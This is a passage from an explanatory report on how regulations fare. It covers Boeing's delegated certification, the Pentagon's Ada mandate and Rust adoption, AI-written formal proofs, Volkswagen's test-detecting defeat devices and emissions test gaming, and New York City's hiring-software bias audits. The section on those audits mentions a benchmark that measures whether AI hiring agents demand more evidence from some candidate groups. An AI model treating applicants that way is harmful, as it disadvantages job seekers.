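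The hazard analysis should have identified the problem. Boeing rated an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major" rather than catastrophic because it assumed that pilots would recognise and counter it quickly. FAA rules don't allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe, so with a catastrophic rating Boeing could not have let MCAS depend on one sensor.

Boeing had evidence against its assumption. Congressional investigators found that in a simulator in 2012, a company test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended activation and considered the result catastrophic.

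Some of the people who knew about this test had authority to act for the FAA. The agency lets selected employees of aircraft companies approve much of the work on its behalf. This is a personnel requirement, because only authorised individuals may give the approval. Rushby, writing before the accidents, noted that employees may know a system better than outsiders do and that the arrangement provides many more reviewers, though he acknowledged that it could look like a fox guarding a henhouse. The arrangement could work well, as it did on the C-130J, where one of these authorised engineers rejected the worst C program and Lockheed replaced it.

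The authorised Boeing employees who knew of the simulator result did not report it to the FAA. The Department of Transportation's inspector general also found that key FAA certification engineers didn't know Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the authorised employees who responded perceived possible undue pressure in their work.

Delegation left the FAA dependent on Boeing's employees to report problems with their own company's design. It did not create the unsafe requirement, and a government engineer who saw only Boeing's hazard analysis might have approved that requirement too. In December 2020, Congress required manufacturers to disclose more safety-critical information to the FAA and allowed fines for supervisors who interfere with employees acting on the agency's behalf.

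## The Pentagon's Ada mandate and the move to memory-safe languages

In 1987 the US Department of Defense ordered its developers to write most new software in Ada, the parent language of SPARK, which had the lowest anomaly rate in the C-130J code review. Developers could use another language only if a senior official granted a waiver. The requirement lasted ten years. Cyber agencies are now asking software companies to switch to memory-safe languages, but so far they have not required it.

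### Why the Pentagon chose one language

In the 1970s, military programmers used an estimated 450 or more languages and dialects, according to the National Research Council's *Ada and Beyond* (1997), a review the Pentagon requested. Each language needed its own tools and trained programmers, and in many cases only the company that wrote a system could maintain it. The Pentagon's computer costs rose by 51% between 1968 and 1973, even though hardware was getting much cheaper. No existing language suited the computers built into weapons and vehicles, so the Pentagon paid for a new one, Ada, which came out in 1980.

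Ada also caught mistakes that C, its main rival, let through. An Ada programmer can declare feet and metres as separate types, and the compiler will reject code that adds one to the other. If a running program tries to read the eleventh entry in a list of ten, Ada raises an error that the programmer can plan for, whereas C reads whatever is in the next piece of memory. The National Research Council judged the 1995 version of Ada technically better than C, C++ or Java for critical systems that must respond within strict time limits.

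The Pentagon first required Ada in 1983, for new mission-critical software. But the early compilers were slow, unreliable and expensive, and the Pentagon still awarded many contracts for software in other languages. A 1987 directive extended the rule to most software the department bought or wrote.

### Waivers that few people requested

To get a waiver, a project had to choose from a list of approved languages and show that its choice would cost less than Ada over the system's life. Commercial off-the-shelf software needed no waiver. Requests went to an assistant secretary of defense or to the top procurement official of the army, navy or air force.

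The services granted most of the waiver requests they received, but they issued only 31 waivers between 1992 and the review. A 1994 survey of mission-critical software found that only 33% of the code in conventional languages, such as Ada, C and Fortran, was in Ada, while 25% was in C or C++, which were not on the approved list. The survey included code from before 1987, so it doesn't show how often projects violated the mandate. Still, the National Research Council concluded that many projects had ignored or manipulated the waiver policy.

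Route Fifty's *Unlock Ada's grip on DOD, report urges* (1996) reported that no Pentagon official had cracked down on developers who used other languages without a waiver, not even Emmett Paige, the assistant secretary in charge of the policy, who had always supported the mandate.

The rule also caused problems when people obeyed it. Some managers feared that a waiver request would reflect badly on them, so they used Ada where it made little sense. Projects avoided good tools for building screens and menus because the tools did not produce Ada code. The rule encouraged managers to choose one language for a whole system, even if its flight software suited Ada and its simulator already existed in C.

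Full compliance might have overwhelmed the waiver system. The National Research Council found that the officials who granted waivers lacked the expertise to evaluate all the requests they would have received if everyone had followed the rule.

The Pentagon's mandate didn't make Ada popular. In a sample of newspaper job advertisements, Ada accounted for less than 3% of the references to languages and tools, while C and C++ each accounted for more than 23%. Only six of the 53 leading American computer science programmes taught Ada. Programmers who wanted to be able to leave the defence industry had a good reason to learn another language. The Pentagon was also planning to cut its yearly spending on Ada support from $10 million to almost nothing by the end of 1997, while still requiring everyone to use the language.

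### Did Ada reduce defects?

The National Research Council collected the available comparisons of Ada with other languages. The table shows three of them.

| Software | Defects per 1,000 lines: Ada | C | C++ | Cost per line: Ada | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compilers and tools at one company | 0.10 | 0.68 | – | $6.60 | $10.50 |
| Military information systems | 3.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 | $30 | $25 |
| Embedded weapon systems | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 | $150 | $175 |

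Ada had the fewest defects in every row, though it was not always cheaper. But both military rows come from a private dataset that other researchers could not examine. Counting by lines can also mislead, because a line of one language may do more than a line of another.

The result of a fourth comparison, of telecommunications software, depends on the unit. C++ had the fewest defects per function point (a measure of how much a program does), with 0.14, compared with 0.17 for Ada and 0.29 for C. The same source put the average number of lines per function point at 53 for C++, 71 for Ada and 128 for C. Dividing defects by lines gives almost equal rates of 2.6, 2.4 and 2.3 defects per thousand lines.

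The National Research Council decided that the data alone could not settle the question. The Pentagon had plenty of figures for Ada but few for C. Companies kept most of the data secret and counted lines of code and defects in different ways, and perhaps only the successful projects reported any. The committee still concluded that Ada was more reliable, relying partly on its own expert judgment and the language's features. Its members included representatives of two firms that sold Ada products.

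### One company's records

The first row of the table comes from *Comparing Development Costs of C and Ada* (Zeigler, 1995). Verdix, which made programming tools, had recorded every change to its products since 1983. By 1994 the products contained about 1.5 million lines of C and 1.3 million of Ada, not counting comments and blank lines.

The comparison is unusually good because the same people wrote both the Ada and the C code. Of the 62 programmers, only one had never changed any Ada and only one had never changed any C. They used the same design methods and tests for both languages. Nobody had planned to compare the languages when the records began, so the programmers had little reason to slant the records.

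Programmers made 0.52 fixes for each new feature in C and 0.25 in Ada. Customers found 1,020 bugs in the C code and 122 in the Ada code. Ada took somewhat more lines to do the same job. After correcting for this, the National Research Council found that C still had 5.9 times as many defects per feature and cost 1.37 times as much.

The main weakness is that the company normally built each feature in only one language. The oldest and largest parts of the product were written in C, and the more experienced programmers tended to work on them. In a sample of the most expensive parts, C needed about 1.6 times as many fixes per feature as Ada, compared with about twice as many overall. This suggests that some of the difference came from the difficulty of the work. Customers had also used the older C code for longer, so they had more time to find its bugs.

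The company also rewrote a few components in Ada. In one of them, an optimiser that makes programs run faster, fixes per feature fell from 0.63 to 0.38. The change of language may not explain the whole drop, because a different team wrote the new version, used different algorithms and could learn from the first attempt. Verdix's business was Ada tools, so its programmers probably knew the language unusually well. Zeigler also worked for the company that had merged with Verdix.

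### Process and architecture

Zeigler considered design, testing, management and programmers' skill more important than the language. The National Research Council agreed, and wanted the Pentagon to pay more attention to its development process and to software architecture (how a system's parts are divided and connected). It cited a cost model's estimate that, for a program of 300,000 lines, a bad process could cost twice as much as a good one and produce five times as many defects.

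That is about the same as the difference in defects that Zeigler found between C and Ada. The claim that process matters more than language therefore rests more on experts' judgment than on these numbers, one of which is the output of a model.

Boeing's experience gives the claim some support. Ada accounted for 70% of the code developed for the 777 airliner, and most of the rest was in C. Boeing found no correlation between a system's language and its number of problems, possibly because aviation's process standard made suppliers find and fix mistakes whichever language they used.

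A language can also improve the development process. NASA found that its Ada projects were cheaper than its Fortran ones because programmers reused more code. Fortran projects showed similar gains when programmers applied the same methods to them. The computer scientist Fred Brooks predicted in 1986 that Ada's greatest contribution would be getting programmers trained in modern design. If he was right, the Pentagon might have got much of the benefit by requiring the training instead. However, Ada's defect rate at NASA stayed below half of Fortran's, so the methods don't explain all of Ada's advantage.

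### The end of the mandate

The National Research Council advised the Pentagon to keep requiring Ada for "warfighting" software, such as weapon control and electronic warfare, and to drop the requirement for everything else. It reasoned that commercial software seldom met the military's needs in these areas, and that the department already had 50 million lines of Ada and people who understood them. For payroll or logistics, the Pentagon could buy cheaper commercial products written in other languages. The rule would apply separately to each part of a system, so a warship could have weapon controls in Ada and display screens in C++.

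The committee recommended that the Pentagon either spend about $15 million a year on Ada's tools and training or drop the requirement entirely. It also proposed replacing waivers with a review in which other experts would examine a project's plans, architecture and choice of language together. This would have made a much narrower tool requirement part of a process requirement.

Paige went further on 29 April 1997, when he announced in *Use of the Ada Programming Language* that the department would eliminate the mandate "in favor of an engineering approach". Projects still had to consider Ada and document their reasons for choosing a language, but they no longer needed a waiver to use a language other than Ada. Kempe (1997), who edited a website for Ada users, reported in *Ada Waivers No Longer Required by US DoD* that the change took effect at once. He doubted that projects would take the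 new criteria seriously, given how they had treated the old rule.

No one knows how ending the mandate affected software defects. Measuring the effect would have required consistent defect data from before 1997, and the National Research Council had just found that the Pentagon lacked such data.

### Memory-safety bugs

The current campaign concerns a narrower set of mistakes. These three lines of C store a user's name and record whether the user is an administrator:

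```c
int is_admin = 0;
char name[8];
strcpy(name, input);
```

The program sets aside eight bytes for the name, but the last line copies whatever the user typed without checking its length. If the user types 20 characters, the extra ones overwrite nearby memory. That memory may contain `is_admin`, and if its value changes from zero, the program will treat the user as an administrator. This is a memory-safety bug. In another common type, a program keeps using memory after giving it up, even though another part of the program may have since stored something else there.

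Memory-safe languages prevent most such bugs automatically. Java, like Ada, checks the length of a list every time a program uses the list. Rust, a newer language that is fast enough to replace C and C++ in operating systems, also tracks which part of a program is responsible for each piece of memory. Its compiler rejects code that might use memory after releasing it.

### Android's move to Rust

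Google has been writing more of Android's new code in Rust while leaving most of the old C and C++ in place. Memory-safety vulnerabilities in Android fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025). *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that they made up more than 70% of all Android vulnerabilities in 2019 and less than 20% in 2025. Because their number also fell, the smaller share can't be explained only by an increase in other bugs.

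Google also found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in about 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in its historical data for C and C++. A rate based on one bug is very uncertain, but even 1.1 per million, roughly the highest statistically plausible rate, would be about 900 times lower than the rate for C and C++. People have had many more years to find bugs in the older code, which exaggerates the difference, but probably by far less than a factor of 900.

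The single Rust bug got past the language's checks, but another safeguard made it harmless. Android's memory allocator, which hands out memory to programs, puts guard areas around large blocks, so writing past the end of a block causes a crash instead of silently corrupting other data. Google fixed the bug before release.

Rust has its own version of a waiver. A programmer who needs to do something the compiler can't verify, such as control hardware, can mark those lines "unsafe", and the compiler then relaxes some of its checks there. About 4% of Android's Rust code, or roughly 200,000 lines, is marked "unsafe". If those lines were as faulty as C code, Google would expect about 200 vulnerabilities in them. Marking code "unsafe" works better than the Pentagon's waivers because the exception covers only the lines that need it, and colleagues who understand the code can see and review it.

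The switch also seems to have made development faster. Rust changes spend about 25% less time in review than C++ changes, and Google withdraws medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. Vander Stoep limited these comparisons to Android's own developers, many of whom use both languages, and to changes of similar size.

No law required Google to do any of this, so it could start with the projects that suited Rust best, train its programmers and wait until the tools were ready. A company that switched languages only because a regulator told it to might not get the same results, as the Pentagon's experience with Ada suggests.

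### What the agencies asked for

In December 2023, cyber agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *The Case for Memory Safe Roadmaps*, which asked software manufacturers to publish plans for eliminating memory-safety bugs from their products. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI later said that companies whose software supports critical infrastructure should publish a plan for existing products in memory-unsafe languages by the start of 2026. The guidance resembled a process requirement, since each company would decide which code to replace first, but it was not binding.

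The NSA (2025), America's signals intelligence agency, joined CISA in publishing further guidance in June 2025. CISA's *New Guidance Released for Reducing Memory-Related Vulnerabilities* (2025) calls memory-safe languages the most comprehensive protection against these bugs. But the agencies accept that companies can't always use them, for instance when they depend on old code or on libraries from other suppliers, according to ITPro's *Want to build more secure software?*

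It is unclear how much the requests have achieved. No known public count shows how many suppliers have published a plan or how many have carried one out. Google's results can't be credited to the agencies, because its vulnerabilities were falling well before 2023.

### The dispute over open-source projects

Android's figures concern one type of bug, and a language that prevents it may do little about the rest. *A Large Scale Study of Programming Languages and Code Quality in GitHub* (Ray, Posnett and colleagues, 2014) tried to measure how the choice of language affects bugs in general. The study examined 729 open-source projects in 17 languages and counted the changes whose descriptions contained words such as "bug" or "fix". Eleven languages had significantly more or fewer of these changes than average. Languages with stricter rules about types did somewhat better, but the effects were small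 compared with those of factors such as project size and team size.

Berger, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2019), in *On the Impact of Programming Languages on Code Quality*, reanalysed the data and found serious errors. The original study had counted some changes more than once, and had counted some translation files as TypeScript programs because both have names ending in ".ts". Programmers who read a sample of the changes labelled as bug fixes judged that 36% were not bug fixes. After the corrections, only four of the eleven languages still showed a statistically significant effect, and those effects were tiny. Ray and two co-authors published a rebuttal defending their methods and pointed out that they had described the effects as small from the start.

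Both groups think language has little effect on the overall number of bug fixes, which is compatible with Google's results. Rust's compiler can reject a program that misuses memory, but it will accept one that charges customers the wrong price. If memory errors are 5% of a program's bugs, eliminating them reduces the total by only 5%, even if they include most of the bugs an attacker could use to take over the machine. This makes a language requirement easier to justify for security than for software quality in general.

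### Cheaper proofs

Developers can also keep the C code and use formal verification to rule out these bugs. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program behaves as specified on every input the proof covers. It has usually taken too much work for ordinary software. Verifying seL4, the core of a small operating system, took 20 person-years.

AI is changing this. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes work with the verification company Theorem in which Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Claude wrote 180 million lines of proof (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), or about 1.5 million per library. It also found bugs that people had missed for years.

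Nobody needs to trust the AI that writes such a proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that a small program can check each step and reject any proof that is wrong, so the AI has to try again. This would help a regulator, because an inspector could run the proof checker and get a definite answer, whereas the Pentagon's officials had to decide whether a project's reasons for avoiding Ada were good enough.

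The answer would be only as useful as the property the developer proved. Anthropic started from fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library many random inputs to see whether it crashes. It proved that 239 of these tests would finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs apply to inputs under 64 megabytes, on a mathematical model of Linux and a RISC-V processor. They don't cover parts of a library that the tests never use, and they don't show that a library's output is correct, since a program that does nothing and exits would also have the proved property.

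Most desktop computers and servers use x86 processors, which are harder to model than RISC-V. A week after Anthropic's report, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reported what the security company Zellic believes is the first published proof of its kind for a complete x86 program running on Linux. Like Anthropic's proof, it covers the finished machine code, so it doesn't depend on the compiler being free of bugs.

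These advances weaken the cost objection to tool requirements and make it less necessary for a rule to name a language. A regulator could require suppliers to show that their software has no memory-safety bugs, whether by using Rust, Ada or a proof about their existing C code. This would avoid much of what went wrong with the Ada mandate, since suppliers wouldn't have to retrain their programmers or give up commercial products that work. It would also allow better methods that haven't been invented yet.

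The difficult part would be deciding what suppliers must prove. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells verification services, argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck becomes writing the specification and choosing the assumptions. A supplier could prove something easy about the least important part of its product, or assume that the inputs an attacker would use never occur. The regulator would need enough experts to catch this in every supplier's proofs, whereas the Pentagon could handle its waiver requests only because so few projects made them.

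## Vehicle emissions tests before and after the Volkswagen scandal

Before a manufacturer can sell a new car model in the European Union, a national authority has to confirm that it meets the EU's pollution limits, a process called type approval. Until 2017, approval depended on a laboratory test in which the law set the car's speed second by second. Manufacturers learned to do well on the test, and many diesel cars that passed it emitted several times the legal limit on the road. The EU then added on-road tests and required new cars to have fuel meters, which show how much of the gap between test results and road performance remains.

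### The old laboratory cycle

The European Environment Agency (EEA) describes the emissions test in *Explaining road transport emissions* (2016). One car represents every car of its model. A driver runs it on rollers, following a fixed pattern of speeds called the New European Driving Cycle, while equipment collects the exhaust. The cycle dates from 1970 and gained a faster section in 1990. It takes just under 20 minutes and covers 11 km at an average of 33 km/h. The car accelerates gently and stands still for more than a fifth of the time.

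In the laboratory, the car runs on rollers that have to imitate the air resistance and friction it would meet on a road. To find the right setting, the manufacturer drives the car up to speed on a track, puts it in neutral and records how it slows down. A car that rolls further on the track meets less resistance in the laboratory, so it burns less fuel there.

The rules legally allowed manufacturers to prepare for the tests in many ways. A manufacturer could choose a very smooth track, overinflate the tyres, use tyres with the least tread allowed and adjust the brakes so that they didn't rub. In the laboratory, it could leave off heavy equipment by classing it as an extra for the dealer to fit. It could also warm the room to the top of the permitted range and calibrate the instruments towards the favourable end of their tolerances. A skilled driver could stay up to 2 km/h below the target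 speed, and the air conditioning was off throughout.

Some technology also saved more fuel in the test than on the road. A stop-start system, for example, switches the engine off when the car is stationary. This saves a lot of fuel in the test because the car is stationary for so much of it, but cars were stationary only about 7% of the time in test cycles that researchers built from records of real driving.

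### Fuel savings on paper

In 2009 the EU set binding targets for the average carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions of new cars. A car's CO2 emissions are almost proportional to the fuel it burns. The official average for new cars fell from 170 grams per kilometre in 2001 to 119 in 2017, and manufacturers met their 2015 target two years early.

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, compared official figures with the fuel that cars used on the road. *From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Díaz and colleagues, 2019) combined drivers' own records, company fuel cards and magazine tests for about 1.3 million cars in eight countries. Real emissions exceeded official ones by about 8% for cars from 2001 and 39% for cars from 2017. ICCT's *Real-world fuel consumption and CO2 emissions of new passenger cars in Europe* (2016) summarises an earlier edition, which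 put the gap at 9% in 2001 and 42% in 2015. The gap more than doubled between 2009 and 2015, just as the targets took effect.

People who log their fuel use may not be typical drivers, but a survey designed to represent German motorists gave similar results. Changes in driving style don't explain the trend either, because the gap tended to jump when a manufacturer redesigned a model. Tietge and colleagues cite one study that attributed more than a third of the gap to the resistance settings and another that attributed more than half to tolerances and flexibilities in laboratory testing.

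The gap between test and road emissions can grow quickly. Suppose a car emits 100 g/km both on the test and on the road, and a redesign cuts its emissions by 20% on the test but only 5% on the road. The gap is then 95/80 − 1, or about 19%. The table adds a second redesign with the same effects.

| | Test, g/km | Road, g/km | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original car | 100 | 100 | 0% |
| After one redesign | 80 | 95 | 19% |
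| After two redesigns | 64 | 90 | 41% |

After two redesigns, the official figure is 36% lower, but the driver's fuel bill has fallen by only 10%. Europe's actual record was similar. Between 2001 and 2017, official emissions fell by 30%, while real emissions fell by an estimated 10%. Tietge and colleagues calculate that the gap cost the average new-car buyer about €400 a year in unexpected fuel expenses.

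### Volkswagen's software

Diesel engines produce a lot of nitrogen oxides, which include nitrogen dioxide, a gas that harms people's health. To reduce these emissions, a car's computer sometimes has to sacrifice performance or fuel efficiency, according to UC San Diego's *Researchers Find Computer Code that Volkswagen Used to Cheat Emissions Tests*. A manufacturer can therefore make a car more attractive to buyers if its emissions controls work fully only during the test.

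Volkswagen's software monitored speed, engine operation, air pressure and other conditions to detect whether the car was being tested. It ran the emission controls fully during a test and reduced them or switched them off the rest of the time. American law calls such software a defeat device and prohibits it. *How They Did It*, by Contag, Li and colleagues, argues that Volkswagen had the opportunity to cheat because the tests followed a standard form and regulators measured the car's exhaust without examining its software.

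The cheating came to light because researchers tested the cars on ordinary roads instead of in a laboratory, using a portable analyser that a car can carry. In 2014 a team at West Virginia University, working with the ICCT, found high nitrogen oxide emissions from Volkswagen diesels on the road. These results led federal and Californian regulators to the software, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) formally accused Volkswagen on 18 September 2015, and the company admitted using defeat devices.

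Volkswagen had sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States, from the 2009 to 2016 model years, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. Those with 2.0-litre engines emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, and those with 3.0-litre engines up to nine times. In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion to settle civil claims. It had also sold cars with the software in Europe.

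The United States already had independent checks on production cars. ICCT's *Real-world vehicle fuel consumption gap in Europe at all-time high* credits them with keeping the American fuel gap from growing as fast as Europe's. These checks can catch a manufacturer that submits a specially prepared car for testing. But if inspectors only repeat the standard test, a car with software that recognises the test will pass again.

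The problem in Europe went well beyond Volkswagen. The EU cut its nitrogen oxide limit for diesel cars from 250 milligrams per kilometre in 2005 to 80 in 2014. The European Environment Agency cites a Dutch study that found early cars built to the 80-milligram standard emitted about 500 milligrams per kilometre in real driving, much the same as cars built to the two previous standards. The International Council on Clean Transportation measured about 560, seven times the limit.

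A car can behave differently outside a test without recognising the test. ICCT (2019) examined two cars with suspected defeat devices and found that their emissions rose sharply after small changes in air temperature. The law fixed the temperature range of the test room, so a manufacturer could design emissions controls that worked well within that range and poorly outside it.

### Why a fixed test rewards the wrong changes

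Gaming an emissions test can be much cheaper than building a cleaner car. Suppose a manufacturer has to reduce its test result by 10 g/km. Improving the engine costs €40 per car for each g/km and lowers emissions both in the test and on the road. Preparing the car better for the test costs €5 per car for each g/km but doesn't lower emissions on the road. If the law limits only the test result, the manufacturer can comply for €50 per car instead of €400.

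When some manufacturers game the emissions test, a rival that improves its engines instead has to charge more or accept a lower profit. Tietge and colleagues make this point about the European targets, which penalised manufacturers that reported more realistic figures. Even a company that would prefer to comply honestly comes under pressure to game the test too.

Checks in real use change the calculation. Let *r* be the cost of a real improvement, *t* the cost of a change that affects only the test, *p* the chance that a road check exposes the difference and *F* the penalty, all per gram. The test-only change is cheaper as long as

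*t* + *pF* < *r*

With a penalty of €100 and a 10% chance of detection, the test-only change costs €5 + €10 = €15 on average, which is still less than improving the engine. With a 50% chance, it costs €55 on average, and improving the engine is cheaper. The same logic applies to any test whose contents a company knows in advance, including a required set of questions for a chatbot.

Regulators can keep using a test even when experts know it is unrealistic. The EEA (2016) told a European Parliament inquiry that specialists had understood the general reasons for the discrepancy between test and road emissions "from early on". Many governments used a model based on real driving to report their countries' nitrogen oxide emissions, while the EU went on approving cars with the old test cycle.

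### Pollutants that did fall

The laboratory tests still did some good. According to the EEA, nitrogen oxide emissions from petrol cars fell significantly in real driving after 2000, in line with the tighter limits. Carbon monoxide and unburnt hydrocarbons from petrol and diesel cars also generally stayed within their limits on the road, and the carbon monoxide limit for petrol cars was 63% lower in 2005 than in 1992.

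Manufacturers used the same driving cycle for petrol and diesel cars, so the cycle alone can't explain why nitrogen oxides fell for petrol cars but not for diesel cars. The most likely reason is that manufacturers had less to gain by turning down the emissions controls on petrol cars. A required test can work fairly well if the cheapest way to pass it also works on the road and doesn't make the product less attractive to customers.

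The CO2 targets probably brought some real savings too. *From Laboratory to Road* estimates that the real emissions of new cars fell by only 2 g/km between 2001 and 2007, then by 17 g/km over the next ten years. The official figure fell by 40 g/km over the same ten years, so the real improvement was a little over 40% of the reported one. Some of the 17 g/km may be due to the 2008 recession rather than the targets, because the recession could have led people to buy smaller cars.

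### Testing on the road

In 2017 the EU began requiring new models to pass an on-road test for nitrogen oxides, using the same kind of portable equipment that exposed Volkswagen. Traffic, hills and weather vary from one drive to the next, so a manufacturer can't design the emissions controls around a single pattern of speeds. This variation also makes the results harder to repeat and to compare between cars, so the EU kept the laboratory test and uses the road test as a check on it.

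The measurements of 500 to 560 milligrams come from diesels approved before this change. They provide a baseline for judging the on-road test, but they can't show how well it has worked.

A new laboratory cycle, the Worldwide Harmonised Light Vehicles Test Procedure, applied to new models from September 2017 and to all new cars a year later. It has faster and more varied driving than the old one, and stricter rules for preparing the car. An EU regulation also introduced a correction for test tolerances, so that manufacturers would gain less by exploiting them.

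The new test cycle made the fuel figures much more accurate. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) uses German drivers' records to compare the old and new cycles. Cars registered in 2018 emitted about 30% more CO2 than their old-cycle values, but only about 8% more than their new-cycle values. A more realistic test gives buyers a better idea of what they will spend on fuel, though it doesn't itself make a car burn less.

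### Fuel meters and the remaining gap

Since 2021, new cars in the EU have had to carry a meter that records the fuel they use and the distance they travel. Garages and inspectors read the meters, and manufacturers and governments send the data to the European Commission. The latest dataset covers 9.9 million cars and vans, according to the European Environment Agency. A manufacturer cannot prepare for this check by tuning a single car, because the data cover years of ordinary driving.

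Díaz and colleagues found that real emissions from cars with combustion engines, including ordinary hybrids, exceeded official ones by 18% for cars registered in 2021 and 19% for those registered in 2023. Agence Europe's *CO2 emissions from cars around 20% higher in real-life conditions* reports that the Commission's first analysis, which had data on far fewer cars, found larger gaps for 2021, of 23.7% for petrol and 18.1% for diesel. German drivers' records show a smaller gap of about 12% for 2023, probably because they include few company cars, whose drivers have less reason to save fuel. Both the meters and the drivers' records show that the gap grew slightly between 2021 and 2023.

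The gap between real and official emissions is far larger for plug-in hybrids. Their real emissions were 265% above the official figure for cars registered in 2021, and 401% above it for those registered in 2023. These cars can run on a battery or on fuel, and the official calculation assumes that drivers use the battery for a certain share of their journeys. For example, if a car emits 180 g/km on petrol and nothing on battery power, and the rule assumes 85% electric driving, the official figure is 27 g/km. If people actually drive electrically 30% of the time, the car emits 126 g/km.

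The official test assumes that plug-in hybrids with a longer electric range drive more on electricity, so a manufacturer can lower the official emissions figure by fitting a bigger battery, even if owners rarely charge it. The campaign group Transport & Environment reports in *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim* that the official average fell from 28 g/km for cars registered in 2023 to 24 g/km for those registered in 2024, while real emissions rose from 138 to 145 g/km. Ordinary combustion cars emitted 169 g/km.

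The gap between official and real emissions still distorts the EU's climate figures. Díaz and colleagues estimate that official emissions from new cars fell by 28% between 2018 and 2023 but that real emissions fell by only 15%, mostly because people bought more electric cars. The 15% may be too low, because the 2018 estimate relies on German drivers' records and the 2023 estimate on meters, which give results about 6% higher for the same years. Adjusting for this would make the real fall about 20%, still well below the official 28%.

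The meters can show a gap, but whether a manufacturer meets its CO2 target still depends on laboratory results. The EU plans to lower the assumed share of electric driving in 2027, and in September 2026 the carmakers' association was campaigning to cancel that change. The Commission must also publish a method by the end of 2026 for adjusting each manufacturer's target using the meter data. Under current law, the adjustments could not begin until 2030.

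## New York City's bias audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 allows employers to screen job applicants with software only if an independent auditor has tested it for racial and gender bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates that they use the software. The law sets no limit on how much bias the software may show in the audit. The city passed the law in 2021 and began enforcing it on 5 July 2023.

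### Which employers the law covers

The law applies to tools that use machine learning, statistics or AI to "substantially assist or replace" human judgment in hiring and promotion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, interprets that phrase narrowly. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a different conclusion.

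Suppose two companies use the same program to score résumés. One bases 60% of its decision on the score and 40% on an interview, so it needs an audit. The other reverses the weights, so it doesn't need one. Outsiders can't easily check how much weight the second company's managers really give the score.

Most employers rent these tools from vendors, but the legal duties fall on the employer. The city's rule, *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* (ETO AGORA), prohibits audits by anyone who helped develop or distribute the tool or who has a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

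### Calculating the impact ratio

The law is a tool requirement because the city specifies the metric. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023) makes auditors calculate a selection rate for each sex and each racial or ethnic group, which is the share of its applicants that the tool moves forward. Dividing a group's rate by the rate of the most selected group gives its impact ratio. With invented numbers:

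| | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 400 | 120 | 30% | 1.00 |
| Women | 300 | 75 | 25% | 0.83 |

Under the four-fifths rule, American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The women's ratio here is just above that level. If the tool had selected 60 women instead of 75, the ratio would be 0.67, and federal officials could treat that as evidence of discrimination. Local Law 144 would still let the employer use the tool, as long as it published the figure.

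For tools that give scores without selecting anyone, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample.

### What the ratio misses

An auditor needs only a count of who applied and who advanced to calculate the ratio, but the ratio doesn't measure whether the tool picks good workers. A program that chose applicants at random would have ratios close to 1 in a large sample. A low ratio doesn't show whether the tool picks good workers either. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces civil rights law in employment, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the question under that law is whether a screening device measures what the job requires. A Local Law 144 audit doesn't have to check this.

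The median can also hide large differences among the top candidates. If 100 men and 100 women apply, and half of each group scores above the median, the impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 16 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 4% of women divided by 16% of men, or 0.25.

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) analysed the 116 audits they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. In 83% of them, some applicants had not given their race or sex. Suppose another 100 applicants in the example above had not given their sex. If they were all women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 75 out of 400, or about 19%, and their impact ratio would fall from 0.83 to 0.63.

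Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data. In the worst case, 70% of the impact ratios would be below 0.8. This is unlikely, since the applicants with missing data won't all belong to one group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same demographic mix as the others, the figure was 28%.

Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, because selection rates for small groups are unreliable. In a group of five people, one extra selection changes the rate by 20 percentage points. But the exclusion often leaves audits with no figures for Native Americans or Pacific Islanders. The law also doesn't require figures on disability, age or pregnancy, so a video interview program that marked down people who stammer could still have perfect ratios for sex and race.

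An audit may not describe the employer that publishes it. Auditors can pool data from several employers that use the same tool, and DCI Consulting's *New York City Local Law 144 “Bias Audit” for HireVue for Adaptability* (2025) uses data on applicants from across the country. If too little real data exists, the auditor can make up test data. Gerchick and colleagues found test data in 16% of audit reports, and in some of these the auditor had produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator.

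Newer hiring tools can treat applicants unequally before they make a decision. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents, measures whether an agent asks for more evidence from candidates in some groups than in others. The city's audits would not detect an agent that selected two groups at the same rate but asked one of them for more evidence.

### A search of 391 employers

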